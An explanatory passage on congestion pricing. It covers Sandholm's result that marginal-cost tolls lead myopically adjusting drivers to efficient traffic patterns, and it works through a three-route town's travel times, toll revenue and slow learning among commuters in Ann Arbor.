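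Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, turned this observation into a general method for a planner who doesn't know how much each person values the trip and can't observe who takes which route. Without knowing these values, the planner can't tell how many people should drive rather than stay at home.

Classical mechanism design handles the first difficulty by asking people to report their valuations and setting payments that make truthful reports optimal. But it then assigns each driver a route, which a planner who cannot observe individuals cannot enforce. Sandholm also shows that no toll can always make the desired route a driver's best choice regardless of what others do. If all drivers value the trip equally and one route is best for one of them regardless of what others do, it is best for all of them, so they all take it.

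He therefore requires only that drivers who adjust myopically learn to behave efficiently. A toll scheme meets this requirement if, whatever the drivers' valuations, the population converges to the efficient pattern from every starting state under every dynamic in a broad class. The class is defined mainly by positive correlation. Marginal-cost tolls that vary with current traffic meet the requirement because they give the game a potential proportional to social welfare. This guarantee is stronger than the usual claim for marginal-cost pricing, which concerns only the tolls at equilibrium.

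The scheme is also simple to run. The toll on each street depends only on the traffic on that street, so no central office has to price whole routes. The planner needs to know how quickly each street slows down as it fills, but not how many people want to travel. Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the tolls at their current values, and traffic will still return to the efficient pattern after a disturbance.

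Varying the tolls has little advantage in the three-route town. Travel times there rise linearly with traffic, so as long as only routes 1 and 2 are worth using, the right difference between their tolls is 2.5 minutes however many people drive. Real roads slow down more and more steeply as they fill, so the right difference changes with demand, and a scheme that finds it automatically becomes valuable.

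Efficient tolls do not by themselves make drivers better off. Each commuter's travel time plus toll rises from 20 minutes to the equivalent of 26.7, because the average driver saves 0.2 minutes of travel but pays a toll worth 6.9. If the town returned the revenue in equal shares, everyone would end up at about 19.8 without any change in incentives. Sandholm's scheme has a parameter that exempts streets whose travel times respond little to traffic. When the number of trips is fixed, this parameter determines how much money the tolls raise, and a planner can use it to reduce that revenue without losing the efficient traffic pattern.

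A city that tries such tolls should allow more time than the commuters' two and a half days. Wu and colleagues infer from the slow learning in Ann Arbor that a new toll's effects may emerge gradually, and that an evaluation covering only the introductory period could understate them.
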